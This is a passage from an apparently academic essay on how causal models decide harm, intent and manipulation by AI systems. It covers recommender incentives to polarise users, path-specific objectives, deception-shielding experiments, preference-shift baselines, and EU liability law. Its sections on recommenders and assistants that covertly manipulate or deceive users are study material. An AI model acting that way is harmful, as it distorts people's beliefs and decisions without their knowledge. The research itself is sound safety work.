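Leaving out a condition can change the verdict. During training, a system may try random actions, and one may happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Without the intent condition, this counts as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that too broad, because the system does not behave this way consistently. The harm condition is also disputed. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, because people tend to leave the default alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's deliberation harms them even if the result is good. The modeler has to decide whether the person's utility includes making up their own mind.

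Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. One can also manipulate someone with the truth, for example by telling a traveler about recent plane crashes to stop her from boarding.

A definition of covert influence must specify what the person is unaware of, which could be how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that a system is operating at all. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as secretly influencing what a user believes, feels or decides in order to serve a goal that the user cannot see. Suppose a user knows that a video app's goal is to make him watch more, but not that it shows him outrage stories for this purpose. The app does not manipulate him under the 2026 definition, because he knows its goal. By Carroll, Chan and colleagues' standard, the influence is covert, because he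 does not know how the app influences his behaviour. A causal model with a single variable for whether the user is informed cannot distinguish knowing the app's goal from knowing its method.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and as coercion if they do not, so the model needs a variable for assent as well as awareness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire.

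### A path through the user's opinions

Incentive has the most developed formal test of the four conditions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility. The test is whether the agent could affect its utility by influencing a variable X.

Let π\* be an optimal policy and d a possible decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what the agent observes, every optimal policy satisfies

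E_π\*[U | X as under d] ≠ E_π\*[U].

On the left, X takes the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision still affects everything else.

We can apply this to the recommender that chooses between plain content (A = 0) and outrage content (A = 1). As before, P = 1 if the user's views become more polarised, and P = A. Let C now be the number of clicks, which is also the recommender's utility. Plain content gets no clicks. Outrage content gets 1 click from an ordinary user and 3 from a polarised one. The best decision is A = 1, which gets 3 clicks. If the recommender showed outrage content but P were 0, as it would be under plain content, it would get only 1 click. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on polarisation.

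Suppose the modeler leaves out P and writes C = 3A. This model still correctly predicts 0 clicks for plain content and 3 for outrage content, and the larger model is a conservative extension of it. But it has no variable for the user's opinions, so we cannot ask whether the recommender has an incentive to change them. The recommender's code, training data and reward are the same whichever model is used. An auditor who had only the smaller diagram would find an incentive to get clicks, which sounds harmless.

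Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Ward and colleagues later showed that the same graphical test applies to their definition of intent. Such a path shows that some equations for the graph would create the incentive, but not that the actual equations do, or how strong the incentive is. The definition of an instrumental control incentive also ignores side effects. If outrage content polarises users but their polarisation has no effect on clicks, there is no incentive to polarise them, however many users are polarised.

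Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user either their preferred genre or addictive content, and they call it manipulative. Their model has no variable for changed opinions. Its equations would be the same if the addictive content were a show that everybody loves, so only the word "addictive" suggests that something is wrong with showing it.

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the system so that the path disappears. They would reward the recommender for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. This changes what the recommender learns to do, which deleting a variable from the diagram would not. They add that the prediction must be about the original user. Designers might achieve this by training the click model on posts that users see individually, so that it does not learn from the effects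 of earlier posts.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether the diagram is enough to show that this design is safe. It adds a variable for how each original variable gets its value. On one plausible interpretation of the redesigned recommender, the resulting graph casts doubt on the original analysis. The paper concludes that the graphical test is reliable only if, apart from the added variables for the agent's decisions, none of the added variables is influenced by anything in the graph. This condition fails, for example, if a company trained its click model on users whose opinions had already shifted. The way opinions shift would then affect the model's predictions, but the original diagram has no arrow for this effect.

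### Marking what the system must not use

Finding an incentive does not show whether it is objectionable. A recommender also has an incentive to influence clicks, which its designers want it to do. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) therefore ask designers to mark part of the environment as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example.

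The agent then maximises a path-specific objective, which is the reward it would get if the delicate state had the value it would have had under a default action, while the rest of the environment responded to the agent's actual choice. Path-specific harm uses the same method, but here the method determines what the agent learns.

Suppose the recommender can also show a puzzle, which gets 2 clicks from any user and does not polarise anyone. What it chooses depends on whether someone has marked polarisation as delicate, and on the default:

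| Is polarisation marked as delicate? | Default | Score for outrage | Score for puzzle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none needed | 3 | 2 | outrage |
| yes | plain content | 1 | 2 | puzzle |
| yes | outrage content | 3 | 2 | outrage |

In the last row, the designer treats outrage as the normal feed, so the calculation assumes a polarised user even for the puzzle. Marking polarisation as delicate then has no effect on the choice.

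Without the puzzle, the recommender would choose outrage even with plain content as the default, because 1 click is better than none. It would polarise the user as a side effect, though it would no longer have an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent not trying to influence it is unlikely to do much damage. They note that proving stability is an open problem.

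In their simplest example, which doesn't involve opinions, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. This agent still takes the short route if the person falls in by accident.

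Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation where users gradually come to prefer the articles they see. They marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, assuming that it is fine to win loyalty by providing a good service. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty kept changing at about the same rate. Someone who sees loyalty as a habit the platform has created might mark it as delicate too. The researchers call the choice of what to mark as delicate "a complicated ethical decision", and say it is hard to know how to divide the real world into variables. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects without further assumptions, such as cross-world ones.

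Cutting a causal path to prevent deception can also remove the incentive to report honestly. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the path from S's choice to T's decision in the war game, S learned the honest policy. In a second game, T bets on a number that only S can see, and S scores only by influencing the bet. With the path removed, S could not gain anything by reporting the number honestly, and it learned nothing useful.

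Their alternative, called shielding, checks each new policy against the definition of deception and rejects any that meet it. It found the best honest policy in both games. But someone has to supply a safe reference policy and the proposition φ, and the check covers only deception about φ. It also goes through every possible context, which is practical only in very small games.

### Whose preferences count as uninfluenced

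Every recommender changes its users to some extent, so a claim that one has shifted their preferences needs a baseline. Suppose a user's political views start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and reach 60 after a year on a platform. They would have ended at 58 with a random feed and at 45 if he had left the platform. The recommender shifted his views by 10 points relative to his starting point, 2 relative to the random feed, and 15 relative to leaving.

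Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that even "no recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's system or no platform at all. They add that users' views might have become more polarised without the recommender, and using that outcome as the baseline would then mean accepting the polarisation.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe an ideal baseline, which is how a user's preferences would change if she could access and process all content instead of seeing only what a recommender selects. Nobody has data on such a user, so they approximate her with one who sees random content. But in their simulation, random content also changed users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

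They compared recommenders that maximise immediate engagement with ones that plan for the long term. They also trained a version of each with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the preferences they would have developed with random content. The scores below measure how much the simulated users would value the items they chose, according to three different sets of preferences.

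| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences with random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender is the best of the four and the penalized one is the worst when judged by users' preferences at the time. Either of the other standards reverses these positions. This reversal does not show which standard is right. The penalized systems were bound to do well on the scores they had learned to maximize, and the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would do better by changing users' preferences.

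Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest instead asking users in advance how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, or asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The two answers may conflict. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified had she known this at the start.

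The assistant's actions affect Alice's later judgment, so if that judgment is its reward, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on it. Using her initial judgment instead avoids this problem, but makes the outcome depend on what she prefers when the system learns her preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that respects his initial preferences never shows him any. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it always shows him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have stopped believing in them.

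They also consider scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time. The first conspiracy video scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because his preferences have changed. After three videos, the total is +100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. They compare eight objectives for such cases and find that all of them either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

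Their most general point is that changing the story can change our view of the influence while the mathematics stays the same. Suppose Bob is watching piano lessons, which he dislikes until he has improved enough to enjoy them. The numbers could be the same as before, but few people would object to a system that kept him watching. As with the golf clubs and the tip, the equations and utilities do not determine the verdict.

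### Decisions that people would not otherwise have taken

The EU AI Act's test for manipulation also requires a baseline for what people would otherwise have decided. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. Starace and colleagues note that the Act exempts research done before a system reaches the market. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption covers systems developed only to study deceptive stimuli.

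The EU AI Act applies if distorting behaviour is the objective or the effect of the technique, but the word "purposefully" leaves the role of intent unclear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, published before the final text, interprets the word using Carroll, Chan and colleagues' idea of a system that plans how its behaviour will affect an objective. Legislators can choose whether to require intent. In financial regulation, Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

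The phrase about decisions that people would not otherwise have taken sets a but-for test, so its result depends on the model, as with other but-for tests. Suppose a loan app shows a false countdown and a woman borrows €5,000.

- **Range:** She would have borrowed €500 without the countdown. If her decision is whether to borrow, the countdown made no difference. If her decision is how much to borrow, it did.
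- **Alternative:** She would have borrowed the same amount from the app without the countdown, but nothing if the app had not existed. The app changed her decision, but the countdown did not. Since the Act is about techniques, comparing the app with a version that has no countdown seems more appropriate.
- **Backup:** A second app shows her the same false countdown, and either app would have been enough to persuade her. Neither countdown is a but-for cause of the loan, just as neither the match nor the lightning is a but-for cause of the forest fire.

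The modeller also has to specify what counts as a decision. A recommender that polarises someone's views without changing any decision would not meet this condition, even though it may have a strong incentive to change those views. If clicks count as decisions, a polarised user's extra clicks would meet it, but there would still have to be significant harm.

Researchers can run experiments to find out what people would otherwise have decided, but the result depends on the comparison group. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. Comparing these users with people who had no conversation would measure the effect of the whole conversation, including any good advice. To measure what the hidden incentive added, researchers could instead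 compare them with people who talked to the same agent without it. If honest advice would have changed people's beliefs just as much, the first comparison would show an effect and the second would show none.

Even with the right comparison group, an experiment may not settle an individual case, just as survival rates do not show which patients a treatment harmed. Suppose 60% of people borrow when they see the countdown and 40% do so without it. If the countdown never puts anyone off, there is a one-in-three probability that a particular borrower who saw it would not have borrowed otherwise. That probability rises to 1 if the countdown puts off everyone who would have borrowed without it.

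## What makes a model acceptable, and who decides

A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to justify the causal model behind the argument, and the opposing lawyer has to know which attacks on that model are fair. Halpern and Hitchcock give this as a reason for working out what makes a model acceptable. They call the choice of variables subjective, but they think we can criticize a set of variables if its equations give false, misleading or incomplete predictions about observations and interventions.

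### Rules for choosing variables

The values of different variables must not be logically related, because the model would then allow impossible interventions, such as making Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". The values of a single variable have to exclude each other. A variable that records whose rock hits the bottle breaks this rule, since both rocks could hit it.

A variable can also presuppose that some event occurred. Suppose Jones dies suddenly just before his 80th birthday, and let D = 1 if he dies then and D = 0 if he lives on. Both values presuppose that he was born, so D has no value if he was not. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model containing D cannot show that his birth caused his death, even though a simple but-for test seems to imply that it did. Similarly, a variable for whether a user liked the recommended video has no value if the recommender recommends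 nothing.

Events at different times need different variables. A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his unattended campfire will start one. With one variable F for a fire and one variable C for camping, we need both C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Giving F separate values for a fire in May and a fire in June removes the contradiction, but the model then implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore use separate fire variables for May and June. A model of a recommender also needs separate variables for different times, because a user's opinions affect what he clicks on, which may later change his opinions.

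In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) also assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis. He favors variables that are well-defined targets for interventions, have unambiguous effects when manipulated, can be set independently of each other, and have relationships that stay stable when background conditions change. Total cholesterol has ambiguous effects, and *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that this would be true even in a study without confounding or random error. The recommender model C = 3A, which leaves out polarization, does poorly on stability because its equation fails for any user whom outrage content does not polarize.

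*A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* instead proposes that modelers justify their choices by citing the limits of the available measurements, data and modeling techniques. That is realistic in science, but in a dispute about harm, one party may control the measurements. A platform that records clicks but never surveys its users' opinions could cite its own records as a reason to leave polarization out of the model.

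### Accurate relative to which possibilities?

An acceptable model has to be accurate, which usually means that it gives the variables their actual values and implies only true counterfactuals. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that accuracy depends on the model, the situation and a space of possibilities that she calls a modal profile.

Suppose one switch controls two lamps. Flipping it up lights lamp 1, and flipping it down lights lamp 2. A single piece of copper wire closes one circuit or the other, so the lamps cannot both be on. If we hold the wiring fixed, "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" are mutually exclusive and must be values of one variable. If someone could have added a second piece of wire, both lamps could have been on, so the two events need separate variables. Whether the rules about logically related and mutually exclusive values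 require one variable or two therefore depends on what we regard as possible.

The truth of a counterfactual can vary in the same way. McDonald describes a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, the pigeon would peck" is true if we hold the factory's range of colors fixed, but false if the chip could have been any color, because the pigeon would ignore a crimson one.

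For the autonomous car that steered Bob into the fence, "do nothing" and "steer into the fence" cover every alternative if we hold the installed software fixed, but not if we consider what the manufacturer could have installed. Neither side's list of options is inaccurate on this point, because the two sides are considering different possibilities.

An accurate model can still be misleading. The Queen asks the Prince to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:20, and the palace serves biscuits only during that time, in a tearoom that is a 20-minute run away. A model that uses one variable with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" is then accurate, and it implies that eating biscuits caused the plant's death. McDonald finds this verdict highly misleading, because the Prince could have done both if the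 palace had been arranged differently. A manufacturer could defend itself with a similar model that holds fixed a budget for only one safety feature, so that the alternative to installing an alert was installing something else.

### Which missing variables matter

The three-variable model of the two rock throwers is accurate, but it does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, following Hitchcock, therefore asked that a model include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of a situation. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that this requirement does not explain which structure is essential. She replaces it with a principle called Evident Mediation.

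Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables, as long as the model stays accurate. Suppose we add a variable P between X and Z, so that X appears in the equation for P, and P appears in the equation for Z. If X also appears in the equation for Z, P partially mediates between them. If P replaces X in that equation, P fully mediates, and we may leave it out.

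This principle would help Bob. In one model from the dispute, the manufacturer computes Bob's outcome O directly from the stationary car C and the car's action F, and the car does not harm him. If we add a variable FH for hitting the fence, it replaces F in the equation for O, so the model doesn't need FH. But if we add a variable CH for hitting the stationary car, O depends on both F and CH. The model must therefore include CH, and we can then hold CH fixed at 0 and find that the car harmed Bob.

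The principle is less useful against the variable Hit, which combined both collisions and also removed the harm. CH and Hit cannot be in the same model because they are logically related, and McDonald does not require modelers to add a variable if they could do so only by reinterpreting one already in the model. To use the principle, Bob would have to find an event other than the collisions that partially mediates between the steering and what happened to him.

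The principle's requirements also depend on which variables the model already contains. For example, a player pockets the 8-ball only if nothing blocks the cue ball, but McDonald requires a variable for blocking only if the model already has a variable for an object that could get in the way. A party that keeps that object out of the model also avoids the variable for blocking.

She accepts that it may be hard to know whether a model is missing a mediating event. She advises looking for obvious omissions and checking whether the model reproduces our intuitions about causation. If a model contradicts an intuition, anyone who wants to keep the intuition has to identify the missing variable.

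### Two models of a railway switch

Suppose an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right one. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on schedule. Halpern and Hitchcock use this case to show that their rules are not always easy to apply. If the model's only variables are the arrival and S, where S = 1 means the engineer throws the switch, then throwing the switch cannot be a cause of the arrival, because the train would have arrived either way. One could add a variable for the train being on each track, but these variables are arguably not independent, since the train cannot be on both. Halpern and Hitchcock prefer to add LB and RB, which represent whether the left and right tracks are blocked. Both tracks are clear here, so LB = RB = 0.

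A modeler can take the state of one track for granted, as the model of the forest fire takes oxygen for granted. This gives two smaller models:

- **Left-track model:** the variables are S, LB and the arrival, and the train fails to arrive only if S = 1 and LB = 1.
- **Right-track model:** the variables are S, RB and the arrival, and the train fails to arrive only if S = 0 and RB = 1.

Both models describe the actual events correctly and follow the rules above. In the left-track model, the train always arrives if S = 0, so throwing the switch is neither a cause of the arrival nor part of one. In the right-track model, changing both S and RB stops the train, but changing only one does not, so throwing the switch is part of a cause, together with the right track being clear. Under the 2005 definition, throwing the switch is a cause by itself.

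Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective, so they can accept that reasonable modelers will disagree. They can also use normality to reduce the disagreement. If a blocked track is less normal than a clear one, we cannot consider a world in which the right track is blocked, so throwing the switch is not a cause in either model. That argument is weaker on a line where landslides often block the right track, but the two sides would then be arguing about landslides, and they could collect evidence about those.

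McDonald argues that causation itself is relative to a space of possibilities, a view she calls causal relativism. Throwing the switch was part of the cause if we allow that the right track might have been blocked, but not if we hold fixed that it was clear. On this view, causal structures are real, and once we have chosen the possibilities, it is not up to us what causes what. But no single structure is the correct one. She expects people to prefer causal claims that hold in everyday conditions, because they can rely on such claims without tracking unusual background facts. Causal relativism explains how both modelers can be right. It is less helpful to a court, which has to reach one judgment and would still need a reason for choosing one space of possibilities.

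Other philosophers remove the reference to a particular model by counting an event as a cause if it is one in at least one apt model. McDonald lists Hitchcock and Brad Weslake among those who take this approach. If parts of causes are included, the right-track model is then enough to make throwing the switch a cause. Ned Hall instead requires an event to be a cause in every apt model, so the left-track model is enough to exclude throwing the switch. McDonald objects that requiring only one apt model also allows every space of possibilities. The Prince's biscuits would then have caused the plant's death without qualification, because they did in an accurate model.

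### A theory that removes the dependence

Gallow's *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021) develops a theory whose verdicts do not change when a modeler removes an inessential variable. Gallow's 2018 draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, explains which variables are inessential. A modeler removes an exogenous variable by replacing it with its actual value in every equation. The variable is inessential if each remaining equation can still produce every value of the variable it determines.

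In the railway example, replacing RB with 0 in the model that has both LB and RB gives the left-track model, and replacing LB with 0 gives the right-track model. The train can still arrive or fail to arrive in each of them, so Gallow would count both as correct if the larger model is. The model with only S and the arrival is not correct by his standard, because its equation for the arrival can never give 0.

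A modeler can also remove an endogenous variable that has one parent and one child, provided that no direct arrow connects the parent to the child. To see why that matters, we can return to the story in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not. Let SH = 1 if Suzy's stone hits the window. The equations are:

- SH = ST
- BT = 1 − ST
- WB = max(SH, BT)

With BT in the model, Suzy's throw is a cause under the modified definition because we can freeze BT at 0. But BT has only one parent, ST, and one child, WB, and no arrow runs directly from ST to WB, so we may remove BT. The equation for the window becomes WB = max(SH, 1 − ST). Setting ST to 0 now breaks the window whatever the value of SH, so Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. The story has not changed, and everything the smaller model implies about Suzy's throw and the window is still true.

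Gallow points out a practical advantage of avoiding such reversals. If one favorable model is enough to establish causation, anyone who denies causation has to check every correct model, and if all correct models have to agree, anyone who asserts it has to do the same. Under a model-invariant theory, either person needs to check only one correct model.

But Gallow's theory also requires dividing each variable's values into default and deviant ones, because people's causal judgments can differ between stories that have the same equations. In his main examples, a neuron's default is to stay at rest. He acknowledges that no theory using this distinction is complete without an independent account of which values are defaults. He also builds the theory to agree with the common judgment that a switch is not a cause, so its result in the railway example is not independent support for that judgment.

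In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow later proposed a theory in which adding variables to a model never overturns a finding that something was a cause. This guarantee does not extend to findings that something was not a cause. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, the philosophers Andreas and Günther regard his 2021 theory as the strongest competitor to their own but argue that theirs fits our causal judgments better.

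Even if everyone accepted the same theory of causation, much of Bob's dispute with the manufacturer would remain open. They disagree about the range of the car's action, and they could also disagree about the default utility. Removing inessential variables does not determine either.

### Who supplies the inputs

No single party knows everything that a verdict requires, and the parties that know the most often have an interest in the result.

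| Party | What it can supply | What it may prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | the system's options, objective and logs | a short list of alternatives and few intermediate variables |
| Injured person | her own utility and what she would otherwise have done | a long list of alternatives and a high default utility |
| Auditor | experiments that separate one variable from another | variables that its tests can measure |
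| Regulator | required safety features and default actions | a baseline that inspectors can check easily |
| Court | the legal test of causation and the burden of proof | a model simple enough to apply to the evidence |

The developer may be the only one who knows that Bob's car could have alerted him if engineers had switched on an existing feature. Bob knows better than the developer how alert he was. An auditor could test how quickly drivers respond, but someone still has to decide whether the average driver or Bob himself is the right comparison.

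### Baselines in law

Legal rules already supply some of these inputs. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss legal standards for seat belt strength. If a belt below the standard breaks in a crash, we could judge it a cause of the passenger's death. If a belt that meets the standard breaks under extreme force, people blame the circumstances of the crash instead. The standard is the default with which we compare the actual belt.

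A contract can supply a default in the same way, as with the shop that has taken Bob's money for golf clubs. Where no statute or contract applies, courts in negligence cases often ask what a reasonable person would have done. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a pedestrian crossing legally jumps out of a car's way and injures a bystander. He is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the law sometimes treats another person's deliberate, malicious act as an abnormal event, which affects whether an earlier act counts as a cause.

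Duties also limit who can be a cause when many people could have prevented an injury. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors, doctor 1 is assigned to Billy, and nobody treats him. Any of the other 99 could have given him his medication, so each doctor's failure to treat him is a but-for cause of his still being sick the next day. Halpern and Hitchcock rank the possible worlds, with higher numbers for less normal ones:

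- no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him: rank 0
- one doctor is assigned and treats him: rank 1
- one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him: rank 2
- one doctor is assigned but another treats him: rank 3

The actual world has rank 2, so we may consider the world in which doctor 1 treats Billy, but not one in which another doctor does. Only doctor 1's omission remains a cause. An accident involving an AI system may raise the same question, because the developer, the company using the system and the person supervising it could each have intervened. A rule that assigns the duty to one of them can determine who counts as a cause without changing any of the equations.

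A legal baseline has the weakness seen in the case of the doctor who followed the guidelines. If the default action is to install a belt that meets the standard, a manufacturer that does so causes no harm relative to that default, however weak the standard is. Manufacturers then have a reason to influence the standard before any accident happens.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) specifies more of the inputs. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

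A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts therefore have a standard that does not depend on the manufacturer's list of options. A car maker could not defeat Bob's claim merely by showing that it had built the car with only two options.

The directive also limits which outcomes count. They include death, physical injury, medically recognized harm to psychological health, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Purely economic loss does not create liability under the directive. The woman who borrowed €5,000 because of a false countdown would therefore need a different legal basis for her claim, and so would a user whose only complaint was that a recommender had made his views more extreme.

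Under Article 10, the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court has to make certain presumptions in her favor:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, if the product violates mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.
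- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and the injured person shows that they are likely.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but they can still change the result when nobody knows the correct equation. Suppose a court finds that Bob's car was defective because it could not alert him, and that his injury is typical of this defect. The court then presumes that the missing alert caused the injury, which here means presuming that Bob would have reacted in time. The manufacturer has to show that he would not have. Its standard assumption that drivers need 10 seconds might not be enough, because it concerns drivers in general. Without the presumption,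 Bob would have to prove that he was fast enough, and he might lose on the same evidence.

The third presumption matters most for AI systems whose behavior is hard to explain. A patient may be unable to show why a diagnostic system missed her tumor, but if she can show that a defect probably caused the delay in her treatment, the court may presume that it did. The company then has to present a causal model in which something else caused the delay.

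However, the presumptions do not specify which variables to use. Whether Bob's damage is typical of a missing alert depends on how specifically someone describes it. "Injury in a collision" sounds typical, but "injury from an automatic swerve into a fence" sounds less so, and a manufacturer could argue that a missing alert does not usually lead to it.

The directive does not define a causal link either, so national courts still have to decide cases like the forest fire, where either of two events would have been enough to cause the damage. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but the court must first find that the product's defect was at least part of a cause.

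### Open contest or fixed rules

One way to choose a model is to let the parties propose their own and attack each other's. This suits accidents that nobody foresaw, because no regulator can list every relevant variable in advance. Each side also has a reason to look for what the other has left out. Bob's lawyer, for example, will look for the variable CH, which the manufacturer will not volunteer. McDonald's suggestion that a critic should produce the missing variable would work well as a rule here, because it turns a vague complaint about a model into a claim that the other side can examine.

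In a dispute, each side may also tailor its model, because both already know what happened and which verdict they want. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that adding normality to the model makes this worse, since a modeler can defeat any claim of causation by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world that would support the claim. They answer that psychological research limits which rankings are reasonable to defend. For example, people's causal judgments depend partly on how things such as hearts and spark plugs are supposed to function. But different kinds of norms can conflict, and each side will cite the ones that help it.

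The outcome also depends on the rule for handling disagreement between apt models. If one apt model is enough to establish causation, the injured person can search for a favorable one, whereas a rule requiring all apt models to agree lets the developer defeat the claim by finding one that doesn't show causation. Under either rule, better-funded parties can search longer.

Fixing the model in advance prevents much of this searching and lets developers know which standard their systems have to meet. Some uses require it. An agent that avoids harm while it acts needs a default and a list of variables before its first decision, so a court can't supply them afterwards.

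But a fixed model repeats its mistakes in every case. If a regulator's model of a recommender omits polarization, every platform can comply while polarizing its users. Developers may also learn which variables inspectors check and shift the harm to variables they don't. And if regulators rely on a developer to write the model because only the developer understands the system, fixing the model in advance lets the developer choose it before there are any injured people to object.

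It therefore seems better to fix some inputs early and leave others open. Regulators can set minimum safety features, default actions and record-keeping duties before a product is on the market, when nobody yet knows whom each choice will favor. The list of variables and the equations for a particular accident should remain open to evidence. An injured person who proposes a new variable could be asked to show that it leaves the relations among the existing variables unchanged, as a conservative extension does, or to give evidence that those relations were wrong.

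Access to evidence would still be unequal. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, once the injured person has made a plausible case. But a company that never measured a variable has no data on it to disclose. Companies can therefore keep a variable out of the dispute by not collecting data on it, unless the law requires them to record it or makes them bear the resulting uncertainty.

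## When the AI system's own world model has different variables

An AI system's world model may lack a variable that the law requires the company to record, because nothing in training led the system to learn it. The system then plans with different categories from the ones people use to judge its actions. Whether this affects a verdict of harm, intent or manipulation depends on whose model the definition uses.

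Intent depends on the agent's subjective model, which is why Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over. Harm requires a model of what could have happened to the affected person and how good each outcome would have been for her. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug can harm him even if she believes it is the right one. Deception depends on both parties' beliefs and on the facts, because the target's belief has to be false.

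Many accusations involve both the model of a person's situation and the system's own model. To judge the claim "The system meant to harm her", we have to ask whether the system aimed at an outcome defined in the model of her situation, so that outcome needs a counterpart in the system's model. A system that is supposed to avoid harm has a similar problem, because it has to estimate harm before it acts and can only use the variables in its own model.

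### A care system that represents only comfort

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to manage pain relief. The system's model has one outcome variable with two values, "comfortable" (utility 1) and "not comfortable" (utility 0). We distinguish three outcomes: alert comfort (utility 1), sedated comfort (0.4) and discomfort (0). The system sedates a patient who would have been comfortable and alert if it had adjusted her painkillers instead.

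If adjusting the painkillers is the default action, the harm in our model is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In the system's model it is 1 − 1 = 0, because the patient is comfortable either way. The models differ in the same way if we use a default utility of 1. The patient's utility is then below the default in our model but not in the system's, so H1 fails in the system's model.

The designers might try to prevent this by giving the system the harm-penalized utility V = U − λh. Suppose adjusting the painkillers works for 90% of patients and leaves the other 10% in discomfort, while sedation always works.

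| | Our model | The system's model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of adjusting | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of sedating | 0.4 | 1 |
| Expected harm of sedating | 0.54 | 0 |
| Expected benefit of sedating | 0.04 | 0.1 |

In the system's model, sedation scores 1 for every value of λ and adjusting scores 0.9, so the system sedates everyone. In our model, sedation scores 0.4 − 0.54λ. Making the system more averse to harm does not change its choice, and it can increase sedation's lead over adjusting. If the hospital treats sedation as the default, the system counts adjusting as harmful to the 10% who would have been comfortable under sedation, and the score for adjusting falls to 0.9 − 0.1λ.

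The system correctly predicts whether each patient will be comfortable, so testing its predictions would not reveal the problem. Its model is a constructive abstraction of ours that merges two outcomes with different utilities.

Changing a system's utility can fix a gap in its goal but not a gap in its world model. For example, a system might track alertness to schedule meals but give it no weight in its utility, and its designers could then add that weight. If the world model has no variable for alertness, a term for alertness in the utility function has nothing to refer to.

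The system harmed the patient by 0.6 without intending to. It intended her to be comfortable. Its model does not include the loss of her alertness as an outcome, so the system did not intend that loss and could not have foreseen it. It therefore does not meet the broader test of indirect intent either.

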